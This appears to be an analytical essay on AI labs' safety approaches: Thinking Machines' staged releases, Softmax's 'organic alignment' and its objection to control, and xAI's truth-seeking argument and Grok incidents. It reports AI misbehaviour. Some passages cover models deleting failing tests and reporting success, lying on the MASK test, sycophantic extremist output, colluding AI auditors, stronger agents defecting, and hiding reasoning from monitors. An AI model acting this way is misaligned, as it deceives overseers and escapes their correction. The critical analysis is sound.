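It also fairly presents the case against publishing weights, which is that publication is irreversible. If somebody finds that a closed model can help make a pathogen, its developer can block the requests, correct the model or shut it down the same day. The developer of an open model can issue a warning and a new version, but the old one stays in circulation. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and had written working attacks without human guidance.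 Thinking Machines asks whether society would be safer if everyone had such a model, but does not claim to know the answer.

Open release looks better if defenders have had a head start, because an attacker can use a flaw the day it is found, while a defender has to write a fix and wait for millions of people to install it. In biology the head start may need to be very long, because weaknesses in the human body can't be patched the way software can.

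A developer could support some of this research without publishing a model's weights by letting vetted researchers examine its internals, which Thinking Machines recommends as an interim step. That would preserve many of the scientific benefits at much lower risk. But the developer would then choose its own critics, and would probably not admit someone investigating whether it had lied about its model. I think this is the best reason to want some fully open models near the frontier, though it only supports publishing models whose worst behaviour is tolerable.

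A technical solution might make the choice less stark. The company suspects that some dangerous abilities depend on particular facts, such as laboratory protocols and reagents, and that developers could leave documents containing them out of the training data. It cites early experiments in which filtering out material on weapons made models worse at harmful tasks and left unrelated abilities intact. A model that never learned something is harder to misuse than one trained not to reveal it. But a strong enough model might work out the missing facts. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking than to biology, because a model that is good at finding bugs in order to fix them already has most of the skills needed to exploit them.

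### Releasing models in stages

For now, the company's approach is to widen access to a model in stages. A small group uses it first, then the public under monitoring, then customers who can fine-tune it on the company's machines, and finally anyone who wants the weights. The order can vary, and a model need not reach the last stage. Tinker falls in the middle of this range. The company admits that it gives a malicious customer more ways to misuse a model than a chatbot would, but the company can still monitor use and intervene.

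The staged release process is the closest Thinking Machines has come to sharing a safety method with the industry, but it is unfinished. The company has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop, though it plans to publish a fuller framework with stop conditions. Until it does, outsiders can check only the order in which it released a model, not whether it should have gone ahead.

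Thinking Machines Lab followed the plan with its next model. On 5 November 2026, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that the 594-billion-parameter model was available only through Tinker and that the company intended to publish the weights "next week", once outside testers had finished. Withholding the weights was a real but brief restraint. However, the company set a publication date before it had the test results, which suggests that it had largely decided to publish and expected the tests to support that decision.

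Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) followed on 20 November, announcing an open-weights model small enough to run on a laptop. The model runs its middle layers three times for each token, so it does more of its reasoning internally and writes less of it down. This raises a safety question because many safety monitors work by reading what a model writes as it reasons. Alongside the release, the company published research on what the model can do without written reasoning, and on how well people can monitor it when it writes out its reasoning or acts as an agent. The company's founding page had promised this sort of work.

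### Who governs the company

Like Anthropic, Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, according to the Wikipedia article *Thinking Machines Lab*. Its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but this duty is fairly weak. Under Delaware law, which most large American start-ups choose, only shareholders, who are the most likely to prefer profit, can sue to enforce it. By July 2025 the shareholders included Andreessen Horowitz, which led a $2 billion round at a $12 billion valuation, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* later reported talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion.

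Murati's personal power probably matters more than the legal form. Press reports in 2025 said her board vote would outweigh those of all the other directors combined. If so, investors can't force her to drop a safety measure, and the other directors can't force her to adopt one. They would also be unable to outvote her the way OpenAI's directors outvoted Altman, however many complaints they collected.

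In June 2026, Murati gave Bloomberg her first major interview in about 18 months. She argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*), a view few people have better grounds to hold. Open weights are one answer she can point to, since they let outsiders inspect a model and use it without relying on its maker. But they give outsiders no say over what the company trains next or when it stops, and if the reports about her vote are right, her own board doesn't have the final say either.

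## Softmax

Softmax is an alignment research company run by Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for about three days during the crisis. It trains many small AI agents together in simple games to learn how they come to cooperate. Unlike most of the other companies founded since the crisis, it does not train frontier models. Its chance of reaching superintelligence first is close to zero, and it probably does little to speed up the labs that might, so almost all the good it could do depends on discovering something that larger labs adopt. Shear seems to accept this. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures*, he says he would be thankful if someone else solved the problem first.

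Shear started Softmax in 2025 with David Bloomin, an engineer who had worked at Google, Facebook and Asana, and Adam Goldstein, a co-founder of the travel site Hipmunk. After Hipmunk, Goldstein studied signaling between cells in the biologist Michael Levin's lab at Tufts University, and Softmax's *Who we are* credits him with bringing the company its central idea. He is now a board member with the title "Founder Emeritus". In late November 2026 the company had two other founders and 21 staff, and was still hiring.

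Deep Tech Week's *Softmax* names three investors, Andreessen Horowitz, Lionheart Ventures and Plural, but doesn't give the amount invested. Andreessen Horowitz also backed Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Lionheart's founder, David Langer, sits on Softmax's board. In June 2025 Shear wanted to make discoveries first and had no near-term business model, according to TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025).

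### Why Shear rejects control

Shear thinks most AI developers use the word "alignment" carelessly. He says in Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, recorded in July 2025, that a system can only be aligned *to* something. When developers don't specify what, he thinks they usually mean their users' wishes, their own goals or a set of written rules. He calls this "hierarchical alignment" because one party steers and the other obeys, according to *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup focused on "Organic Alignment"*.

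Softmax's main objection to control, in *Align to flourish*, is that it works only until the rules or the person in charge are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter. Softmax calls control a "deceptive trap" because it works best on weak systems, where people need it least.

Shear also objects to steering AI on moral grounds, saying that an AI that is a being rather than a tool would be a slave if people steered it. He worries even about a powerful tool that obeys perfectly, because he thinks few people are wise enough to be trusted with one. According to a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025), he wants an AI that cares about people and can refuse harmful requests. Sutskever similarly hopes for AI that cares about sentient life, but Shear has said much more about how he would try to produce it.

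Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, pressed Shear on this in the same conversation. Krier distinguished getting an AI to follow instructions from deciding whose values it should serve. He thought language models had made parts of the first problem easier than people once expected. He looked to liberal democracy, where people with different values argue and coexist, as a guide to the second. He agreed with Shear that nobody will settle morality once and for all, but was unsure what that meant for building an actual system.

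Shear replied that even following instructions involves more than Krier suggested, because people can give an AI only a description of their goal. In Krier's example, a robot told to "clean the room" puts the baby in the trash, which fits the description but isn't what the speaker meant. The AI has to infer what the speaker wanted and then work out which actions would achieve it.

Shear is right that obedience is not enough, but few alignment researchers would dispute that. His argument is less convincing as a reason to give up control. An AI that disagrees with its operators may know better, or its training may have given it bad values. Control is most valuable while the operators can't tell which. Softmax does not reject control completely. In *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay for the company, Agarwal (2026) calls written rules and an operator's power to shut a system down "important",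 but thinks an AI also has to keep up with people's changing values.

### Cells that share a goal

Softmax calls its alternative organic alignment, which occurs when individuals who depend on one another adopt the flourishing of the whole group as a shared goal. The company's favourite example is the body. Cells first specialise into roles that support each other, so a liver cell and a muscle cell do very different things, but both serve the organism. The group then becomes a new individual, with goals that nobody could work out by adding up the goals of its cells. Softmax sees the same process in animal packs, families and nations.

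Shear stresses that the work of alignment never ends. A body keeps adjusting how many red blood cells it makes, and a family lasts only while its members keep repairing their relationships. He thinks morality is similar, since people once accepted slavery and later learned that it was wrong. An AI with a fixed list of values could not learn this way. He compares such an AI to a child who only follows rules, and thinks both would be dangerous.

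Patrick McKenzie, who hosts Complex Systems, pointed out that cells sometimes stop cooperating and become cancers. Shear has accepted the comparison, writing in an online discussion that organic alignment fails like a cancer and hierarchical alignment fails like a coup, and that a body needs an immune system as well as cells that try to behave. This is a sensible answer, but it concedes a lot, because an immune system is itself a form of control that finds and kills misbehaving cells.

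Bodies are also an unusually easy case. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and a liver cell's genes reach the next generation only if the whole body has children. Evolution therefore strongly favored cooperation among cells, but humans and AIs have no comparable link. Families and teams are closer models because their members have interests of their own, but they break up far more often than bodies do.

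### Training agents in groups

Softmax's plan, as the company set it out in 2025, has four steps:

1. Train agents in small groups by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns by trial and error while the others are learning too.
2. Use these groups to check a mathematical theory of how agents come to share goals.
3. Treat each well-aligned group as one larger agent, and train the larger agents together.
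4. Repeat this until the agents are capable enough to align with humans.

In simpler forms of reinforcement learning, the world behaves the same way throughout training. In a group of learners, however, each agent's best move depends on what the others have just learned, so a fixed strategy soon stops working. Softmax believes that only a very general learner, "something as powerful as evolution or culture", can succeed under these conditions. It expects its agents to become more capable as they move through these steps, with alignment leading "the whole way". This resembles Safe Superintelligence's promise to keep safety ahead and shares its gap. Softmax's mission statement does not specify what result would show that a group was unfit for the next step.

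Agarwal gives a more concrete reason for training agents this way. He discusses an online poll in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Red is always safe for the person pressing it, which is a simple game-theoretic argument for choosing it. But if 45% of people press blue anyway, they die.

Chatbots often chose blue when they answered quickly and red when they reasoned at length. Agarwal warns that this pattern is only suggestive, because small changes in wording can change their answers. He suspects that training on mathematics and programming teaches models to find the best individual move while treating everyone else's choice as fixed.

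Agarwal's remedy is "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution". Models had read a great deal of code before they became good programmers, and they improved sharply once developers trained them on problems with automatic checks. Agarwal expects social reasoning to need the same treatment, in environments where bargaining, reputation and broken trust have real consequences. The comparison is reasonable for skill but weaker for Shear's goal, which is agents that care. A program that passes a good set of tests has done most of what its user wanted, while a high score in a cooperative game shows only that the agent was rewarded for cooperating.

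### The games it has released

The company's first public game was *Cogs vs Clips*, part of an open-source package. Teams compete to capture junctions and expand their territory, and agents take specialised roles such as miner, scout, aligner and scrambler. The game belongs to the Alignment League Benchmark, a suite of games that Softmax uses to try to measure how good a teammate an agent is, as well as how clever it is.

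Softmax rates agents by drawing teams at random from a pool and scoring each team as a whole. It then estimates each agent's "value over replacement policy", or how much the agent improves a team compared with a stand-in. If teams average 100 points with the stand-in and 112 with the agent, its value is 12 points. Because an agent's partners keep changing, it can't get a high rating just by landing on a strong team. Softmax starts new agents in a qualifying pool and promotes those that score above a threshold.

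By November 2026 Softmax had built a wider platform on this idea. People work with a coding agent such as Claude or Codex to build a player and enter it in leagues. Anyone can publish a new game, or "coworld", for free. Users can also inspect each match, as Softmax's *Platform overview* explains. The emphasis has shifted somewhat from the 2025 plan of growing aligned agents from small groups, since the home page now invites visitors to "level up" a coding agent. In 2025 Shear described the language models behind such agents as mirrors of their users, with no real self.

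Ranked leagues can also reward players for harming their rivals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* addresses how to reward entrants in tournaments meant to find cooperative strategies. If only rank matters, taking ten points from the player just above you helps as much as earning ten yourself. Softmax's team scores avoid part of this problem because an agent that sabotages its own team also hurts itself, but it still has a strong incentive to harm the other team. Human groups often cooperate in this way too, including in war.

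Softmax has published little research. Its *Essays and research* lists eight pieces from March 2025 to October 2026, two of which Shear wrote with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 model. None is a research paper, and the mathematical theory has not appeared there. Outsiders can play the games and build their own, which is far more access than Safe Superintelligence gives anyone. But they have no published experiment they can use to judge organic alignment.

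### Whether cooperation carries over to people

Softmax bets that agents able to stay aligned with one another will also stay aligned with people. It also promises on its home page that the cooperation and negotiation skills that agents learn in its games will "carry into the real world", but offers no evidence there.

Researchers have studied a smaller version of the problem, called ad hoc teamwork, for about twenty years. It means working with unfamiliar partners. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the field to the limits of agents that developers optimise together. An agent can look like a good teammate by memorising its usual partners' habits. To rule this out, *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) gives agents different partners in testing than in training, and includes some that contribute very little on their own.

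Softmax's random teams help with this, but every partner still plays the same game and is scored the same way. A human colleague may be slow and inconsistent, fail to follow what the AI is doing, and want things that no score measures. Sutskever has complained that models do well on tasks like the ones they practised but generalise badly beyond them, and that complaint applies here too.

There is also some evidence against the company's bet. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams of aligned models on 12 tasks set in an AI consultancy and an AI software team. The teams found more useful solutions but were more misaligned. Softmax could fairly reply that it wants to train models to live in groups, and nobody had trained these models to do that. But the result shows that agents can work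 well together while serving people worse. Loyalty between AIs could itself be a danger, for example if an AI auditor covers up for the AI accountant it is supposed to check.

Larger labs have the same gap in their knowledge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) expects agents to interact much more often soon, but acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about what this will look like at scale. A small lab could make a real contribution here without training a large model.

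It remains doubtful that agents skilled at cooperating will come to care about others. People cooperate partly because they want others to approve of them. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* traces much of the disagreement about alignment to whether powerful AIs will have a similar drive. If they don't, families and teams are a poor guide to how they will behave. Softmax's games would need to create this drive, but an agent can win them without it.

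### What stops a stronger agent from leaving

Softmax defines organic alignment as something that arises among individuals who depend on one another, but a much stronger AI might not depend on people at all. Suppose two agents each earn 3 points a round by cooperating. Either can cheat once for 5 points, after which cooperation ends and both earn 1 point a round. An agent that cheats in the first round has 7 points after three rounds, but would have had 9 by cooperating. If one agent becomes strong enough to earn 4 points a round alone, it does better by leaving however long the game lasts, and its partner has no way to punish it.

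Shear replies that an agent that already shares the group's goals will use its extra intelligence to stay aligned, so growing smarter makes it safer. If the stronger agent valued its partner's points as much as its own, staying would be worth 6 points a round to it and leaving only 5 (4 of its own plus 1 of its partner's).

But this reply assumes that the training has worked. An agent that cares and one that merely calculates will both cooperate as long as cooperation benefits them, and their scores may look the same. In the discussion of *Humans are alignment generators*, a critic points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face each cared more about reaching the goal than about the damage, and that AIs first have to be aligned with us individually. The response is that Shear's work starts from this premise, and that nobody has achieved individual alignment yet.

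Shear's idea of an immune system among AIs is not much help if one AI is stronger than the rest of the group combined. Agarwal would prefer a world of many AIs with limited power, held in check by reputation, audits and institutions. That would be safer as long as none of them became much more powerful than the others, but the frontier labs will decide whether one does, and Softmax has little say. Agarwal acknowledges that natural cooperation has also produced cancers, slavery and factory farming, and that competing AIs might quickly get better at hiding their motives.

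Shear told McKenzie that AI able to build more AI would be a change on the scale of the origin of life or of language. He said that once language existed, any other creature had "better hope that you're inside the thing that humans like". If AI becomes dominant, people will depend on its favor in the same way.

Softmax could test part of this on its own platform by giving one player such a large advantage late in a game that it no longer needed its partners, then seeing whether it kept helping them when that left it worse off. Outsiders could build the same game as a coworld. A good result would not prove much, since a capable agent might realise it was being tested, but if the strong player usually stopped helping, organic alignment would have failed in the easiest setting its makers could design.

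## xAI's argument that a truth-seeking AI is safe

Elon Musk founded xAI on the hope that AI will find people interesting, which is more modest than Emmett Shear's hope that AI will come to care about them. In April 2023, Musk told Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", an AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he said this "might be the best path to safety", because such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out people, who are an interesting part of the universe.

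### The case for a new company

Musk regretted that OpenAI had become closed, profit-seeking and closely allied with Microsoft. UnHerd (2023) reported that he wanted to create a third option alongside OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two dominant developers. He also complained that developers were training chatbots to be "politically correct" and to lie.

Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, after accusing companies like OpenAI and Google of developing AI without considering the risks to humans, according to FBC News' *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe* (2023). That evening he told two members of Congress, in an audio discussion on Twitter, that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could. He didn't think a pause was realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way", according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*. This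 meant making it "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to choose whose morality to use, and because a model that has learned what good behaviour is might start doing the opposite.

Two days later, Musk held another discussion with xAI's founding team. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, reports that Musk said all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system were probably less interesting than humanity. According to a summary posted in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, he also called it very dangerous to teach an AI to lie, and promised that xAI would let its models say what they believed to be true.

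Much of this resembles Anthropic's case for entering the race. But Anthropic's founders had mainly thought OpenAI was careless, while Musk also thought his rivals' training methods were making AI more dangerous, and he proposed a remedy. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin later recalled that he and Musk had both felt the need for a company "with a different kind of mission", according to SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025).

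Musk also said he started xAI because spectators don't get to decide the outcome and because he did not want one company to monopolise AI. *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) quotes him describing xAI as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. The timing complicates his claim that he started the company because a pause was unrealistic. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) cites a Nevada filing that dates X.AI Corp. to 9 March 2023, before Musk signed a public letter calling for a pause later that month.

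### The argument in four steps

Musk never set out his reasoning formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Developers can make truth or curiosity an AI's main aim.
2. An AI with that aim will value interesting things.
3. Humans are more interesting than anything the AI could replace them with.
4. The AI will therefore preserve humans, and in a good state.

Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, published on Astral Codex Ten on 17 July 2023. He valued curiosity highly and shared Musk's unease about companies programming one culture's morality into AI. But he thought that xAI could not build a maximally curious AI, and that the result would be terrible if it did.

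### Giving an AI the right aim

Alexander doubts that xAI could build such an AI, because many different goals can produce the behaviour that developers reward in reinforcement learning. If xAI rewarded a model for acting curious, the model might uncover Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons. Its goal might be the one Musk intends, or it might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It could best achieve the second goal by destroying the solar system, since an empty one would contain no unknown facts.

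The AI might instead be drawn to complexity. One standard measure of a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest description that is enough to reproduce it. A string of random digits usually has no description much shorter than itself, so by this measure random noise is more complex than a novel of the same length. An AI that sought complexity in this sense could behave well throughout training and later prefer noise to people.

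Alexander acknowledged that every lab has trouble giving a model the aim it intends, but he thought Musk's choice of aim made the problem worse because that aim is hard to undo. In his view, developers who build an AI that follows orders can order it to try being curious and tell it to stop when it starts dissecting people, whereas an AI that is only curious has no reason to listen.

The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* raises the related problem that people are curious about some truths and bored by others. Most are far more interested in what Arthur said to Bob about Charlie than in the electrons of a carbon atom. An AI that shared our sense of what is interesting would need to have absorbed many of our values, but Musk had hoped that curiosity would let him avoid specifying them.

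#### Why accurate beliefs don't settle it

Musk treats truth-seeking and curiosity as nearly the same thing, but his argument depends on curiosity, because accurate beliefs help an agent get what it wants without determining what it wants. For example, a poisoner and a doctor can agree completely about what arsenic does and still have different goals.

Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this objection with Musk in February 2026, pointing out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had made real discoveries. According to Patel's transcript, Musk answered that people stuck in a system they can't escape will do physics within it. His answer may excuse some physicists, but it doesn't help xAI's argument, because it implies that someone can be rigorous about physics and still build weapons for a terrible government.

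Developers training a model also need a way to decide which answers are true. In engineering they can run a test, and Musk told Patel that "reality is the best verifier", since a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel replied that a model could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. Programmers already see a small version of this when a model deletes a test that its code would fail and reports success.

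Experiments can't settle most disputes about politics or ethics, so human raters or the company's owner have to judge the model's answers. A model rewarded for agreeing with its owner learns to predict the owner's opinions, and an owner who is sure of those opinions can't distinguish this from learning the truth. Musk wants Grok, xAI's chatbot, to say things that are "correct, not politically correct". He had rejected programmed morality because someone must choose whose morality to use, but the same objection applies to truth, since someone must choose whose judgement of it to use.

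### More interesting than what?

An AI that wanted to understand the universe might still not value interesting things. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that an AI that wants to know where humanity is going will find the question easiest to answer if humanity isn't going anywhere. He also notes that the mission is ambiguous. It could mean that humans come to understand the universe or only that some mind does, and the second reading doesn't require humans.

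Even if the AI does value interesting things, Musk's comparison with Mars is too favorable to humans, because the AI would be choosing between people and whatever else it could make from the same matter and energy. Alexander suggested intelligent lizard-people, who might start to appeal to the AI after it had studied humans for a thousand years. Patel said humans were probably less interesting than "the thing it could turn us into".

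Musk gave Patel a better answer than the one about rocks. He said that eliminating humanity would yield only a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and that the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. He may be right that the AI would gain little. Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest of the solar system would give up very little by leaving Earth alone.

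But needing few resources protects people only if the AI gets something from keeping them that it can't get with fewer. Mowshowitz asks why an AI that cared about variety wouldn't make its robots different from one another. The AI could also scan everyone and study the copies, as Alexander predicted, which would preserve much of the information without preserving the people.

### Interest is not kindness

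Musk's argument is weakest in its claim that the surviving humans would be in a good state. Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He suggests that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, he writes, but after seeing the results they returned to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

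The forum post makes the same point about society, arguing that a maximally curious AI would not end poverty because it would want to see what people do in extreme conditions. It might also stop ageing for only some people, to study a society with an immortal elite.

Musk has used chimpanzees as an analogy since 2023, saying that people could exterminate them but choose not to, and he pointed out to Patel that we have set aside protected zones for them. This is fair evidence that a more intelligent species can spare a weaker one, but poor evidence that curiosity is the reason. Scientists put chimpanzees in laboratories out of curiosity, and people who thought this was cruel did much to get them out. Chimpanzees have also lost a great deal of forest to humans who bear them no ill will.

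These objections don't make curiosity a bad trait in an AI. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal but says it can't be "the whole alignment strategy". An AI that also cared about people's welfare and accepted correction could be curious without much danger, but most of its safety would come from that care and its acceptance of correction.

### The better case for honesty

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI, offered a more modest defence in 2024, speaking for himself in The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. He thought some version of truth-seeking might be safe, but he did not defend truth as an AI's only objective. He asked, "What theory of truth?", since different theories would have different consequences. He also noted that Musk had at other times proposed civilisation's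 happiness or human autonomy as the goal.

Hendrycks understood Musk to be worried about society as well as about individual AIs going wrong. On this reading, people will have to make important decisions very quickly as AI grows more powerful, and will make them badly if they are poorly informed. A more truthful chatbot and more objective news summaries could reduce that risk, whatever the chatbot's ultimate goal.

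This supports a weaker claim than Musk's, that honest models are safer than models trained to say false things. Developers learn about a model's plans and mistakes partly by asking it, and they lose that source of information if the model learns to deceive them. Deception may also spread from one subject to another. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to put security holes in code without telling the user, and it became hostile to humans in unrelated conversations. A model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a class did not become hostile.

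Musk often illustrates the danger with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL was ordered to take the astronauts to a monolith without telling them about it, and in Musk's reading it decided that it had to take them there dead. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie. Mowshowitz thinks the story is about an AI that does what its makers asked for instead of what they wanted. Both readings fit, because the order to keep the monolith secret made it deadly to follow the mission literally.

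A policy of honesty does not require a developer to remove a model's refusals to explain how to make a pathogen, because a model can withhold information without lying. Hendrycks said that xAI's rule at the time was roughly to allow whatever was legal. He personally preferred a standard of reasonable care, under which a model would avoid causing the kind of foreseeable harm that ends up in court.

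The claim that a truth-seeking AI is safe is also a poor reason to start a company, because other labs train their models to be honest too. xAI would have to show that its models were more honest than theirs, and in 2024 that was hard to measure. Hendrycks said the usual test, TruthfulQA, seemed largely to track how much computing power had gone into a model.

### How Musk's argument changed

By 2025 Musk sounded less certain of the outcome. At the launch of the Grok 4 model that July, he said AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, but that he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). In an undated version of the argument on the quotation site Quotewise, he says an AI should care about truth, curiosity and beauty. He says truth will keep it sane, curiosity will lead it to foster humanity, and a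 sense of beauty will make the future great. With beauty added, the argument no longer depends on curiosity alone, but beauty has the same defect, since collectors pin butterflies to boards because they find them beautiful.

Musk gave the fullest restatement of the argument to Patel in 2026. He argued that an AI must exist to understand the universe, so it will want intelligence to grow, diversify and last longer. It will also want humanity to keep expanding, because it will be curious about where humanity goes. But Musk no longer promised humans much. He expected them to hold less than 1% of all intelligence eventually, and thought it foolish to assume they could control the rest. He wanted to make sure humans were "along for the ride". "These things are only probabilities," he said, adding that the AI might not adhere to its mission.

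Musk did propose checking models with what he called debuggers, tools that trace a model's mistake or attempted deception back to its origin in training. xAI was working on them, and he praised Anthropic's work in the same area. Such tools would help with the problem Alexander raised in 2023, that developers can't tell which aim a model has learned. Mowshowitz worries about how Musk would use them. If developers use the tools' output to train a model, it may learn to hide its reasoning from them.

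Testifying at the OpenAI trial in April 2026, Musk gave a different account of what makes AI safe. He said the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety protocols, he said the company could not be safe because it sought a profit. He later acknowledged that xAI is also for-profit. If he was right about profit, xAI's own structure is a danger, and a curious model would have to be safe despite it. The two accounts would be consistent if commercial pressure led companies to train models to lie, but xAI would then face the same pressure.

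OpenAI's lawyer also suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material. Musk answered that reading such things does not make you racist or sexist. This is reasonable, since a mind can know about something without valuing it, but it counts against his own argument, because an AI could likewise learn everything about humanity without coming to value it.

Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, still uses the slogan *Understand the Universe*. It says its mission is to build tools that help researchers solve hard problems, and that it builds AI to advance "human comprehension and capabilities". This wording resolves the ambiguity Mowshowitz found, since human comprehension requires humans. But the tools it describes are ones people use, while Musk expects AI that people can't control.

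## What xAI did about safety

Nobody can yet test whether a truth-seeking superintelligence would preserve humanity, but outsiders can check whether xAI made Grok truthful and whether the company followed its own safety rules. There is a long public record on both, partly because Grok answers people publicly on X, the social network Musk owns.

### A draft with the numbers missing

In May 2024, xAI and other AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks by an international summit in Paris the following February. In a draft dated 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened, xAI (2025) put off choosing its limits until a future version. Another version ten days later had a placeholder X for each limit, with a suggested figure beside it (xAI, 2025). The company planned an update "within three months".

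The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI later said that Grok 4 had begun training around September 2024, so the draft would not have covered the company's next major model.

The suggested limits were strict. On a test of practical virology, the limit was 15%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best language models already scored 35.4%. GPT-4 had also exceeded the suggested limits on multiple-choice questions about biological and cyber weapons. xAI wrote that safeguards would be adequate "only if" Grok stayed within the final limits. To meet that condition with limits like these, xAI would have had to make Grok less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects than its rivals, or train it to refuse the questions.

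### Two breakdowns on X

The three-month deadline passed in May 2025 without an update. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had often promoted, in replies to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. The change had directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic.

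xAI didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Something similar had happened in February, when users found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder, blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI, and the company removed the line.

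In early July xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

In its apology on 12 July, xAI gave a different cause. It said an update had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours, including ones to be blunt, match the tone of the post Grok was answering and keep the reply engaging. As a result, it said, Grok had copied extremists when it answered them. xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please".

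This explanation is plausible, but it counts against xAI's claim to put truth first, since a model told to match its audience will say false things to people who believe them. It also raises doubts about the new review process, xAI's fix from May. xAI did not say that anyone had evaded the process in July, so either the reviewers missed the instructions or the process did not cover the code that restored them.

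Publishing Grok's prompts was still useful because it let outsiders see what xAI had told Grok to do and when xAI changed those instructions, which few other developers allowed.

### Grok 4's late safety report

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. Other leading developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, when they release a major model. Nolan (2025) reported eight days later that Grok 4 still had none. The company said it had run its own evaluations but gave no details. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the release publicly. They worked for competitors, though their complaint was easy to check.

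xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. By then people had been using the model all summer without knowing what its developer had found.

### The final rules, and what happens if a model breaks them

The final Risk Management Framework appeared the same day, three months late. In it, xAI (2025) extended the rules to existing models but dropped the draft's suggested limits on dangerous knowledge and skill. It also dropped a set of proposed tests for whether a model wants power or resists changes to its values. Two numerical limits remained:

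- **Weapons:** Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, from a set xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
- **Honesty:** Grok must lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK.

The first limit is loose. A model that answered 4% of restricted questions at random would pass, but if each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 questions would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and xAI can block a user who keeps trying, but a low average answer rate does not mean that a persistent person will fail.

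MASK gives a model a reason to lie, such as speaking for a company with something to hide, and compares its answer with the one it gives when asked neutrally. The 50% limit, which was the example figure in the February draft, is loose for a company whose founder considers it very dangerous to teach AI to lie. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4 lied 43% of the time and Grok 4.1, released that November, lied 49% of the time when it reasoned before answering, so both met the limit.

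AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". This is mostly right. A model that lies because its instructions push it to is being obedient, while the worry is that a model will deceive its developers to protect a goal they did not give it. A low score would be welcome, but it would not rule out that kind of deception.

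xAI called the two limits its criteria for deploying a system, so a model that breaks one should not be released. But it also wrote that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risk shown by a particular test. Crossing a limit therefore triggers no fixed response, and nothing in the framework requires the company to stop training. The company also softened its plans for an emergency. In February it "would immediately notify" the police of an imminent threat. By August it "may" notify them, if it decides that this is warranted.

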